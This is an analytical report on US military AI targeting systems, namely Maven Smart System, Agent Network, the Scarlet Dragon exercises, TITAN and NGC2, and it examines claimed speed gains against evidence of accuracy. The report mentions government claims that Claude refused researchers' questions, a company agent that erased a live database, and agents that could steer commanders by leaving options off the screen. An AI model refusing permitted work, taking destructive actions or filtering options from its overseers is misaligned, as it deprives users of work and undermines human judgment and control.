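CSIS similarly argues that MSS can speed up decisions without a loss of rigor. Whether this happens depends on what a command does with the 97 minutes saved. It could give the analyst an hour to study each target and still finish sooner than before. It could also send through 33 times as many targets at three minutes each, or decide that one minute is enough. Neither Cukor's estimate nor Stanley's demonstration provides evidence of which option commands have chosen.

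Stanley has also described the gain in speed in different ways. In March, he said that the task he had just demonstrated used to take hours. In his May testimony, he said that MSS and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds," and that the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. These claims could all be true of different tasks, but he does not say which steps any of the times include. Software might be able to search an image or rank some weapons in a few seconds, but that is not enough time for a lawyer to read a target file or for an aircraft to arrive.

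### Language models and the dispute with Anthropic

MSS also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir supplies them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which has tools for asking questions about documents, setting up assistants and building new functions without writing code. An analyst might ask whether similar trucks had stopped at the warehouses before. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that these models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An anonymous NGA official told her that they make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without saying what the official measured. The models' answers may take longer to check than computer-vision detections. An analyst can check a detection by comparing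 its yellow box with the photograph under it, but would have to go back through a thousand detections to check a summary of them.

The models in MSS came from Anthropic, an American AI company whose Claude was the first leading commercial model on the military's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company wanted to keep two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current models were not reliable enough. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

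In August a California court struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the judges thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and has challenged the ruling.

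By then, the Pentagon had apparently replaced Claude in MSS. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all MSS work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said MSS users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was defending the Pentagon's decision while the appeals court was still considering the case, and he cited no test of whether the new models were more accurate.

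On 20 November he told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities." He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications," according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such a ban would cover much of what MSS does and go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic described. It is also hard to reconcile with reports that the military used Claude through MSS in the war with Iran.

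### Agents that look for targets

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to add AI agents to battle management and targeting. An agent is a program that carries out a task for its user, often in several steps without a new instruction for each. These agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds," according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Stanley's office leads the project with three regional commands, and the contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

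In the MSS workflow, the analyst begins with a photograph in which software has marked the truck. An agent might connect the photograph with an intercepted message and a report on air defenses, then offer the commander an attack on the truck as one of several options. The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets." But the commander can choose only from the options on the screen, so an agent influences the choice if it leaves out a less urgent or less violent one. The Pentagon also wants the agents to support "predictive targeting," according to MeriTalk. That could mean predicting where a known truck will drive next, or proposing a place to attack before anyone has seen a truck there.

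The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation of the tools as it develops and fields them. In August, the Potomac Officers Club, which organizes events for the defense industry, still described Agent Network as a future capability. Public reporting does not show that any command has used Agent Network to choose targets, or how it performed in tests.

Experts disagree about how much such agents can do. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each word or part of a word it handles, and that it will make errors on tasks that need more. This limit applies only to the model itself. An agent can pass some calculations, such as flight times, to ordinary software, but it is harder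 to pass on the task of deciding whether three reports describe the same truck.

Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He pointed to a company whose agent had erased a live database, and warned about agents that run with no log and no person responsible for the decision. A Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs was a major challenge. In May, Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Some give guidance on the law of armed conflict, though he did not say whether anyone had relied on that guidance to validate a target.

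## The Scarlet Dragon exercises and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, did more than any other Army unit to turn MSS into a targeting system. It commands four divisions, including the 82nd and 101st Airborne, and its job is to send troops abroad at short notice. Since 2020 it has run exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers use MSS to find and attack practice targets while the companies that write the software watch the soldiers and revise the software.

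In 2020 the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps," according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The Army was adopting longer-range sensors and needed a way to find and attack targets far behind an enemy's front line. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander in 2024, said in a speech that MeriTalk reported that Kurilla considered the exercises "innovation out of necessity."

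Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who ran the work, was the corps's fire support coordinator, the officer who matches artillery, rockets and aircraft to targets. He later became its "AI fires officer." The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Project Maven, but Drew Cukor, the project's director, wanted to connect intelligence with the units that shoot. He found that O'Callaghan and Kurilla wanted the same. People in the intelligence community had other plans for the money, and Probasco heard in interviews that the change caused friction.

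Kurilla judged the project by how efficient targeting became, rather than by whether developers delivered features on schedule. This left developers free to drop an approach that did not work. It may also explain why nearly all the results officials have published are times and staff numbers.

### From one tank to a network of sensors

The corps first tried MSS in August 2020. A program scanned satellite images of the training grounds and picked out a decommissioned tank. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and its crew destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, according to the opening of an article by Katrina Manson reprinted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). O'Callaghan told her that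 it "showed us the art of the possible." Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the test "did not go especially well." Both accounts can be true, since the rocket could have hit the tank after slow and awkward preparation.

Scarlet Dragon began later that year as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025). By December the corps was working with Marines and a real missile. An algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open in commercial satellite imagery, the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, and the Marines hit the tank.

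Each exercise since then has moved from simulation to live fire. In a simulation, the staff can work through invented targets repeatedly, and a lost message or a wrong coordinate does no harm. Real units join in and fire only once messages get through reliably.

In October 2021 the Navy, Air Force and Marines joined the exercises, and O'Callaghan said the corps wanted to find "the best shooter for the target or the least worst-case shooter," according to C4ISRNET's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021). If the nearest rocket battery has run out of ammunition, for example, the staff should be able to see at once that a Navy aircraft could reach the target instead. According to Janes, a corps spokesman told reporters that the exercises were intended for large-scale combat operations, meaning war against a large, well-equipped army.

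Cogbill compared the early exercises to "a pickup game" because no higher headquarters had approved them and units joined if they wanted to. That changed in early 2023, when the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, connected Scarlet Dragon with its own global experiments and began funding the exercises. Staff could then practice passing a target from a task force in the field up to the defense secretary or the president. The Space Force and members of NATO also took part that year.

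Scarlet Dragon 26-1 ran from December 1 to 11, 2025. It was meant to test a single data layer connecting sensors with decision-makers and the units that shoot, according to BizFayetteville's *XVIII Airborne Corps concludes exercise Scarlet Dragon* (2025). In one part, described by St Clair, HIMARS crews practiced driving a launcher off a transport plane, carrying out a quick fire mission with target data from MSS and driving back on board. In another, soldiers used Sentinel radars and SGT STOUT vehicles, which carry short-range air defenses, to track Apache helicopters and drones. They sent the tracks to corps headquarters to see whether it could warn troops on the ground sooner. An experimental "mothership" drone also released smaller drones in flight.

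Air defense differs from finding a parked tank because a drone may arrive before anyone could study a satellite image. St Clair, an Army major writing for the Army's website, gives no times or success rates for either part.

The corps held another exercise in spring 2026, covered in Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson described trying one route after another to move the data until his team found the most reliable. In August, more than 50 companies came to Fort Bragg to test drone-detecting sensors before the next exercise, 26-3, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (2026). The corps also planned to take the series to Japan late in the year for Yama Sakura, an annual exercise with Japanese ground forces.

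### Ninety days at a time

The Pentagon usually writes detailed requirements for a system and then waits years for a contractor to meet them. For MSS, O'Callaghan set goals 90 days at a time. Developers wrote or changed software to meet them, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and their complaints shaped the next goals. Software companies call this approach DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations.

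A contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped companies as needed. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 had taken part, and some of the people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. The program sometimes gave two companies the same task and compared the results. During exercises, company engineers sat beside soldiers and marines, taught them the system and noted what annoyed them.

Soldiers could therefore report a fault to someone able to fix it. In one case they noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times operators turned off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. These soldiers were checking the output closely enough to notice it getting worse, which is a good sign. But they may have missed other errors, and Probasco does not say how long the algorithm had been getting worse before anyone noticed.

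The program also retests the algorithms on the same schedule and sends them back to the companies for changes. "Every 90 days, we have another notch, another baseline to measure to," Cogbill said in 2024. He said the results improved every time but gave no scores.

### From 743 minutes to less than one

Cogbill said that a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than twelve hours, in the December 2020 exercise, and that by August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute. He had joined the corps only in June 2024, so others had made most of the measurements he was reporting.

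The corps already had an algorithm searching satellite images during its slow first attempt in 2020, so the improvement from 743 minutes does not compare targeting with and without Maven. The corps lacked a working connection between that algorithm, its own staff and a Marine missile unit. Its first attempt was also far slower than ordinary practice 17 years earlier. StrategyPage estimated that strikes on time-sensitive targets in Iraq usually took about an hour in 2003.

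The fast figure is harder to interpret because neither MeriTalk nor Army Times reports when the clock starts. A target pass presumably ends when the firing unit has the target's details, so the figure excludes the time the rocket needs. If the clock starts once an officer has approved the target, the software only has to deliver a message. A minute is plenty for that, and the system would be a useful fix for a communications problem. If the clock starts when the satellite image arrives, the same minute has to include detection, an analyst's check of the label, any legal review and the commander's approval, which would leave people almost no time to think.

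Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth claimed that one cell went from "hours to minutes." This is less dramatic but easier to use, because he specified that he meant the time from sensing a target to engaging it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports the best-known result of Scarlet Dragon, which is that the corps, using MSS, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-sensitive targeting cell, "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history." The corps used roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

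She cites no source for the comparison and does not say which measure of performance the corps matched, for example the number of targets handled in a day or the time taken for each. According to Kometer, the 2003 cell worked on more than 3,500 targets in 21 days, which is about seven an hour. If the corps matched that rate with 20 people working at once, they would have had almost three hours of combined working time for each target, so the corps would have saved staff without anyone having to hurry.

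It is also unclear whom the figure of 2,000 includes. Orban counted 25 people in the 2003 cell, and Heinloo counted about 672 airmen in the headquarters around it. Probasco's phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the figure includes a wider group of supporting staff. Later accounts dropped this distinction. Army Times wrote that the cell "used" more than 2,000 staffers, and Breaking Defense, reporting on a speech by Whitworth in May 2025, wrote that it "had 2,000 personnel."

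The ratio of one to a hundred seems to compare a cell using MSS with a 2003 cell plus its supporters. Counting only the people in each cell gives 20 with MSS against 25 in 2003. Including supporters on both sides would add to the Army's 20 the engineers sitting beside them, the developers at a few dozen companies and the people who built and maintained the recognition models. MSS may still have saved a great deal of labor, because much of the support in 2003 went into gathering and passing on information that the software now collects.

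The 2003 cell also did different work from the corps's cell. It was fighting a war, and it directed aircraft, which need fuel, crews and safe routes, whereas the corps mainly directs artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call planning air attacks "significantly more complex" than the Army's targeting cycle, but they were discussing the regular three-day planning cycle for air missions. Diverting an aircraft already in flight is simpler than that, though still harder than sending a fire mission to a battery.

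Sources disagree about the date of the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022. CSIS attributes it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, and Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps had "recently" managed to "match and even exceed" the older cell. The corps may have achieved it more than once. But if Probasco's later account is right and it happened in 2022, her team probably did not observe it, because the research for her first study began in June 2023.

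Probasco's study relies mostly on interviews. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team spoke with current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors. The stories about bad weather and disabled algorithms came from these interviews. The researchers also attended one development exercise, in June 2023, where they saw engineers teaching soldiers and O'Callaghan introducing companies to the people who needed their software. The corps also gave the team data from MSS, but Probasco does not say whether the comparison with 2003 came from those data, from an official or from her team's own calculation.

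She chose her sources well for studying how the Army managed to build the software, but they are less suitable for judging how well it worked. Her center, CSET, had a formal agreement with the corps and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and O'Callaghan gave several interviews. O'Callaghan, Whitworth and Palantir's chief technology officer were among the speakers at the center's event on the case (CSET, 2024). An outsider could hardly have studied a classified system without such help. But no independent evaluator has published a check of the comparison, which officials and analysts have repeated for two years.

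### The source of the 1,000

In the same study, Probasco writes that Army leaders hope MSS will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. She counts both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions. She does not name the leaders or say why they settled on 1,000.

Whitworth's speech nine months later is the other main source, and his sentence on the goal matches hers almost word for word, including "choosing and dismissing targets." He spoke at the event on her study and may have been quoting it, or both may have used the Army's own language. Either way, his speech is weak evidence that the goal has a second, independent origin.

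Dismissals count as decisions, so a cell could meet the goal by approving ten attacks and dismissing 990 nominations as farm vehicles, duplicates or objects it had already struck.

The published versions also differ on who is supposed to make the decisions. Probasco refers to "firing units." Army Times quotes her center as saying that the system should help "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, but its headline refers to "small Army teams." Fifty firing units could reach 1,000 an hour if each made one decision every three minutes. One commander would have to delegate nearly all of them.

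Whitworth said in May 2025 that Army leaders "are trying" to meet the goal, and no later public report appears to claim that they have. The closest figure comes from Manson, who told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. The larger figure averages about 208 an hour, a fifth of the goal. The rate could be higher in some hours, however, and "process" might mean much less than deciding whether to attack.

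### The time for each decision

One person making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, about enough time to read a label and press a button.

A cell of 20 has 72,000 person-seconds in an hour, or 72 for each of 1,000 decisions. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer each handle every target, they have 24 seconds apiece. This assumes that all 20 people do nothing else, although some would have to run communications or track ammunition.

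In Manson's 2024 article for Bloomberg Businessweek, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, an officer estimated handling about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with about 30 without it. The table shows this estimate from practice beside the goal.

| Case | Targets or decisions an hour | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| One officer without Maven | 30 | 2 minutes |
| One officer with Maven | 80 | 45 seconds |
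| The goal, with one person deciding | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| The goal, with 20 people and one handling each target | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
| The goal, with 20 people and three handling each target | 1,000 | 24 seconds per person |

At 80 decisions an hour each, thirteen officers working separately could make 1,000. On these numbers, a 20-person cell could reach the goal if only one person had to review each target. If three people each had to spend 45 seconds on every target, the cell would need 38 people.

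The officer's estimate is one person's impression, and it doesn't show which work Maven removed. The extra 75 seconds per target without Maven could have gone to opening files and copying coordinates, or to looking at a second image. According to GZERO Media, Manson has also described an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first and later clicked "accept, accept, accept." The targeter may have come to trust the software because it had been right, or may have stopped looking carefully.

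Staff would also spend more time on some nominations than on others. If 900 of the 1,000 were obvious mistakes that someone could dismiss in ten seconds, they would take up 9,000 of the cell's 72,000 person-seconds, leaving more than ten minutes for each of the other 100. If only 500 were that easy, each of the rest would get a little over two minutes. The time available for a serious case therefore depends heavily on how many obvious mistakes the software nominates. At the same hourly rate, a better recognition model that nominated fewer farm vehicles would leave the cell with more hard decisions and less time for each of them.

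Because people also work in parallel, a cell could make 1,000 decisions an hour even if each target took 20 minutes to pass through it. About 333 targets would then be in progress at once, or roughly 17 for each member of a 20-person cell. A lawyer could send one target back for a better picture and turn to another in the meantime. Nobody has to work on a target while it waits, but the average of 72 seconds of work per decision stays the same.

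The hourly rate doesn't count any work done before the hour begins. In deliberate targeting, analysts may have spent days on a file for an enemy air base, and the officer on duty only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Staff can also group targets. Six rocket launchers parked in one field might count as six decisions, although an officer would consider the field, the surroundings and the evidence once.

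These qualifications make the goal more plausible for some targets than for others. Tanks in a column in open desert can be grouped and approved quickly, but a house that may contain one particular man has to be considered separately and more slowly. Preparation done last week may also be out of date if his family has since come home.

### Errors, civilians and decoys

"It's not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables," Benson told St Clair about Scarlet Dragon. This is a sensible way to invent software, since people can try an odd idea and abandon it the same afternoon. But it makes the exercise a poor measure of performance, because if nobody has defined success beforehand, officials can later choose the time or comparison that looks best.

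Errors should be easier to count in an exercise than in a war, because the organizers know where every practice target is and can compare that list with what the cell approved. But the published accounts of Scarlet Dragon do not include the share of targets that the software missed, the share of its labels that were wrong, or the number of wrong labels that people accepted. Without those figures, readers cannot distinguish a cell that makes 1,000 good decisions in an hour from one that makes 900 good ones and 100 bad ones.

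Civilians are also mostly absent from the exercises. Live fire takes place on a closed range, where nobody lives next to the target. Organizers can write civilians into a scenario, but these appear unexpectedly only if someone has scripted it. Looking for civilians is among the slowest parts of a targeting decision in a city, so a time measured on an empty range probably understates how long the same cell would take in a city.

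The early targets were not hidden either. The tank used in December 2020 was an inflatable one standing in the open. Armies use inflatable tanks to draw fire, so in a war the hit that the corps counted would have been a missile wasted on a decoy. Iraqi crews fooled American pilots with decoys in 1991, and an enemy who knew that software was searching for tanks could set out many decoys, each of which would add to the number of targets the cell handled in an hour.

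Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the military to use such software more widely, list related risks for two other uses, ammunition supply and air mission planning. Staff may spend less time cross-checking information, trust the computer over their own experience, or come under pressure to make complex judgments with less time and fewer people than they need. Cogbill's safeguard is a person who can "be that override if the AI starts to stray." Stepping in when something looks wrong is less demanding than approving each target on its merits, and it works only if the person has time to notice the problem.

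The corps could test at Fort Bragg whether a targeting cell makes more mistakes as it works faster. Organizers could mix decoys, school buses and targets with outdated coordinates into the nominations, then record how many of these the same cell approved at 30, 80 and 300 decisions an hour. If the share of bad approvals didn't rise with the pace, the Army would have evidence that 1,000 decisions an hour could be "high-quality".

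## Tests of the Army's TITAN ground station and Next Generation Command and Control

The XVIII Airborne Corps runs Scarlet Dragon from a corps headquarters, but divisions and artillery batteries in the field also need to find targets and receive orders to fire. The Army is developing two systems for them. The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) is a vehicle-mounted station that collects data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. Its software proposes targets for long-range rockets and artillery. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network with shared data and applications, and the Army wants it to replace the separate systems that units use for artillery, supplies and airspace. If a TITAN crew finds an enemy rocket launcher, NGC2 can send the launcher's location to a battery.

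### TITAN's two versions

Palantir and Raytheon, an older defense company, competed to build TITAN. The U.S. Army said that each had to deliver a prototype, and that it planned to choose between them after soldiers had tried both and the companies had taken part in a final demonstration. Palantir won in March 2024. *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024) reported that Palantir's contract was worth $178.4 million and covered ten prototypes, five Advanced and five Basic.

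The Advanced version can receive data directly from satellites. The Basic version can use satellite data but has no direct downlink, according to C4ISRNet (2024). Its crew presumably needs a connection to another ground station. The Advanced version travels on a medium-sized Army truck, and the Basic version usually on a smaller armored vehicle. After feedback from soldiers, the Army decided commanders should be able to mount TITAN on more kinds of vehicles. In 2025 the Army and its contractors spent three months adapting the Basic version to the light Infantry Squad Vehicle, according to Minadeo (2025), in *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN ISV prototype*.

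In December 2024 the 1st Multi-Domain Task Force, which combines long-range weapons with intelligence, cyber and space specialists, became the first unit to receive an Advanced TITAN prototype (Glidewell, *1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN*, 2024). Palantir had delivered all ten prototypes by September 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. Five were on trucks, three on armored vehicles and two on squad vehicles.

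Minadeo had reported that the Army expected to decide on production in the first half of 2026. The Army announced the first production orders on 1 September, for four Advanced and four Basic stations over the next 18 months. Palantir received $127 million and Anduril, the defense company that builds the hardware, received $65 million. That is $24 million per station, compared with $17.8 million per prototype under the 2024 contract. An earlier Army notice had described a production contract of up to $1.5 billion for nearly 100 stations, or about $15 million each, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s TITAN Production Deal May Be Worth $1.5 Billion*. The three amounts may cover different mixes of hardware, software and support, so the price has not necessarily risen.

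### What the TITAN analyst approves

Maj. Dell Barnes, a product manager for TITAN, compared targeting to looking for one particular needle in a basket of needles. He told reporters that ten years ago an analyst had to examine every needle. TITAN's software discards the irrelevant ones and recommends those more likely to be right. The analyst then approves or denies each recommendation before it goes to a unit that could attack the target.

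Barnes called the analyst "the approving authority," but he also promised that there would always be "a human on the loop," which is a different arrangement. If TITAN requires approval, a nomination waits until the analyst approves it. With a human on the loop, the software sends the nomination onward unless the analyst stops it, so a distracted analyst would let more through. Most of what Barnes said fits the first arrangement, and he may have picked the wrong term. The Army could clear this up by explaining what happens to a nomination the analyst neither approves nor rejects.

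Barnes said that approved nominations go to the staff who handle artillery and rockets, so that a commander, rather than the analyst, can decide whether to attack. This allows a second check, including of whether the attack would be lawful. But the staff and commander could also repeat the mistake that reviewers made over the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when each office assumed that an earlier one had confirmed the location.

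The Army tested TITAN in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large technology exercise at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. Officials said TITAN's software combined images with intercepted signals to locate targets more accurately, and that stations spread across the training area covered more targets by sharing data. They gave no figures for either claim. Col. Jonathan Lipscomb, who manages the program, said units were able to nominate and attack the targets TITAN sent them.

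When asked what needed improvement, Lipscomb said that tactics and procedures might be part of it, and wondered how to "change culture" so that units would accept what the technology gave them and act on it. He did not explain why units might fail to do so. They may have been slow to act on good nominations because their procedures did not cover a new source. They may also have doubted the nominations, in which case the Army would need to know how often the nominations were right before asking soldiers to accept them more readily.

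### One data layer, two contractors

Suppose a scout reports an enemy tank at a bridge. With separate systems, one soldier might enter the tank as an artillery target while another types the same report into the software that routes fuel trucks. In NGC2, the report goes into a shared data layer, where both applications can read it. The data layer relies on computers that store and process the information, and on radios, satellite links and private 5G networks that carry it.

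A shared data layer removes a lot of retyping, but it also spreads errors further. If a scout reports the wrong bridge, that mistake reaches both the artillery and the fuel trucks.

According to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*, the Army tried NGC2 with a battalion in March 2025 and then looked for companies that could expand it to a division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers. In July, Anduril won the contract for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. Lockheed Martin led work on a parallel version for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

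The two divisions ran different tests. The 4th prototyped the whole system, while the 25th tested mainly the data layer, on a network that the Army had already modernized under a separate program (Smith, 2026, *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*). If the 4th lost its connection more often, for example, the cause might have been its new radios rather than Anduril's data software.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions and Lockheed to help install it, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). This was about a month before Capstone 6, the largest test of the system. The Army planned to link the two divisions by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*).

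### The Ivy Sting live fires

The 4th Infantry Division tests NGC2 in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, each of which adds units or functions. At Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025 at Fort Carson, Colorado, the division fired the first live missions with the system, according to *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the soldiers had not planned to fire the M777, a towed howitzer, with the new software so soon, but went ahead because everything was ready.

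Target data passed from division headquarters to the guns through Palantir's Target Workbench and Anduril's Lattice Mesh, which moves data between devices. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* describes this setup as faster and more reliable than the older systems. Anduril counted 26 live missions, according to a Reuters report in The Sunday Guardian.

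Twenty-six missions show that the connection worked, but they are too few to show that it was reliable. Even a perfect record would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten, because a system with that rate would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing 26 missions without a failure. A count of missions fired may also leave out attempts that failed before the gun fired.

The series' best-known claim about speed came from Ivy Sting 3, in December. "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds," Maj. Walt Ange told The Washington Times (2025). Ange headed the cell that coordinates aircraft with ground forces, so he may have meant the time needed to clear the airspace before a shot. The whole process from sighting a target to hitting it could hardly take seconds, because a howitzer crew has to aim and load, and at long range the shell alone can take about a minute to land.

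The new artillery software also could not yet calculate every mission that the division needed, so a time from the exercise that covers only the software's missions could understate the average for all missions. Suppose the software prepares eight missions in 30 seconds each, and soldiers need ten minutes for each of two others that it cannot handle. The average for the software would be 30 seconds, but the average for all ten missions would be almost two and a half minutes.

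Lockheed Martin makes the same claim of "minutes to seconds" for the 25th Division. Its *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* attributes the gain to AI and shared data at Lightning Surge 4, the fourth in that division's own series. Neither Ange's remark nor Lockheed's claim includes the start and end points of the timing or the number of missions. The Army's accounts of the two series give no measured fire-mission times either, so the claims can't be compared with the 743 minutes that the XVIII Airborne Corps recorded in 2020.

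Reports on Ivy Sting 4, held in early February 2026, offer better evidence of progress because they describe specific tasks. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that the division went from firing one networked artillery system to firing six. The division also practiced supplying troops, monitoring soldiers' vital signs and working through jamming. In one mission, an Army howitzer fired at a target that the Marine Corps had supplied through its own data. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that this has proved "shockingly difficult" in the past, although it sounds easy. Australian and British forces also connected to the system for the first time.

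Most of these events tested how quickly target data reaches a gun, and they provide much less evidence about how well anyone identified the target. In one fully digital mission in 2026, the target came from a forward observer, a soldier who watches for targets and reports them (U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*). The software sent the observer's report to the gun, saving time on messages and calculations without changing who had looked at the target. TITAN does change who looks, because its software searches sensor data and an analyst sees only what the software recommends. When NGC2 relays a TITAN nomination, the battery can receive a target that no soldier has watched from the ground.

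In May 2026 the division held Ivy Mass, a larger exercise that combined real units with simulated ones. Soldiers entered data on handheld devices, and the system passed it to the artillery headquarters. According to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, a fire support officer then used the targeting information to send the mission to the guns. This is the clearest example of a human in the loop in public accounts of NGC2, since the officer has to act before the guns receive the mission. But the Army does not say how much of the evidence the officer sees, or whether the software stops the officer from sending a mission that nobody has checked for civilians.

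### The security memo of September 2025

On 5 September 2025, less than two weeks before soldiers fired the howitzer at Ivy Sting 1, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal Army memo on the NGC2 prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and had a role in authorizing the system. The memo described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes and governance," according to ExecutiveGov. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not see into or control the platform well enough to ensure that it was secure, and complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

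Chiulli worried mainly that an enemy could get into the platform and stay there unnoticed. The memo said the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of this and the outside companies' applications running on it. An intruder in a targeting network could move a target's coordinates a few hundred meters, or delete the marker for a friendly platoon, and so lead an officer who followed the procedure correctly to approve the wrong attack.

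Reuters published the memo's contents in early October. Anduril replied that the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot," and the Army said it had resolved the risks. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Even if true, this would not answer Chiulli, who had judged the whole system, including other companies' applications.

By the summer of 2026, NGC2 included more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. Army officials told Axios that every application goes through code scans and risk assessments before soldiers use it, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defenses over the past year (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and cut it off while investigators looked into it.

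The Army had evidently built some of the monitoring that Chiulli found missing. But the main risk described in the memo was an undetected intruder, and catching one suspicious application doesn't show that every intruder would be caught. A better test would be to have a skilled team attack the network during an exercise, then compare what the team did with what the defenders noticed. Cyber Command may have done this, but the Army has not published the results of its assessments.

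### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

Capstone 6 was a much harder test of reliability for the 4th Division than the firing ranges at Fort Carson. About 10,000 of its soldiers fought a ten-day mock battle against a dedicated opposing force at Fort Irwin in late July. A DefenseScoop reporter watched for four of those days.

Soldiers liked seeing one another's locations in real time and liked some of the AI applications. They also told DefenseScoop that equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not display all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, according to Axios, and some kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

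Losing the connection for even a few minutes can be dangerous. A tablet might still show a friendly platoon beside a road after the platoon has moved into the village that an artillery battery is about to hit. Officers would need to see how old each position is and know when to confirm it by radio. The whiteboards were a sensible precaution, but a unit that falls back on them works as slowly as it did before.

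Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The announcement also claimed that NGC2 had increased the number of targets soldiers could attack in a given time, but gave no figures. The exercise at Fort Irwin could test whether target information reached the right unit in the heat, with an enemy trying to interfere. It could not test whether a shell would have hit the target, because the tanks and snipers were firing blanks.

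### Audits and independent tests

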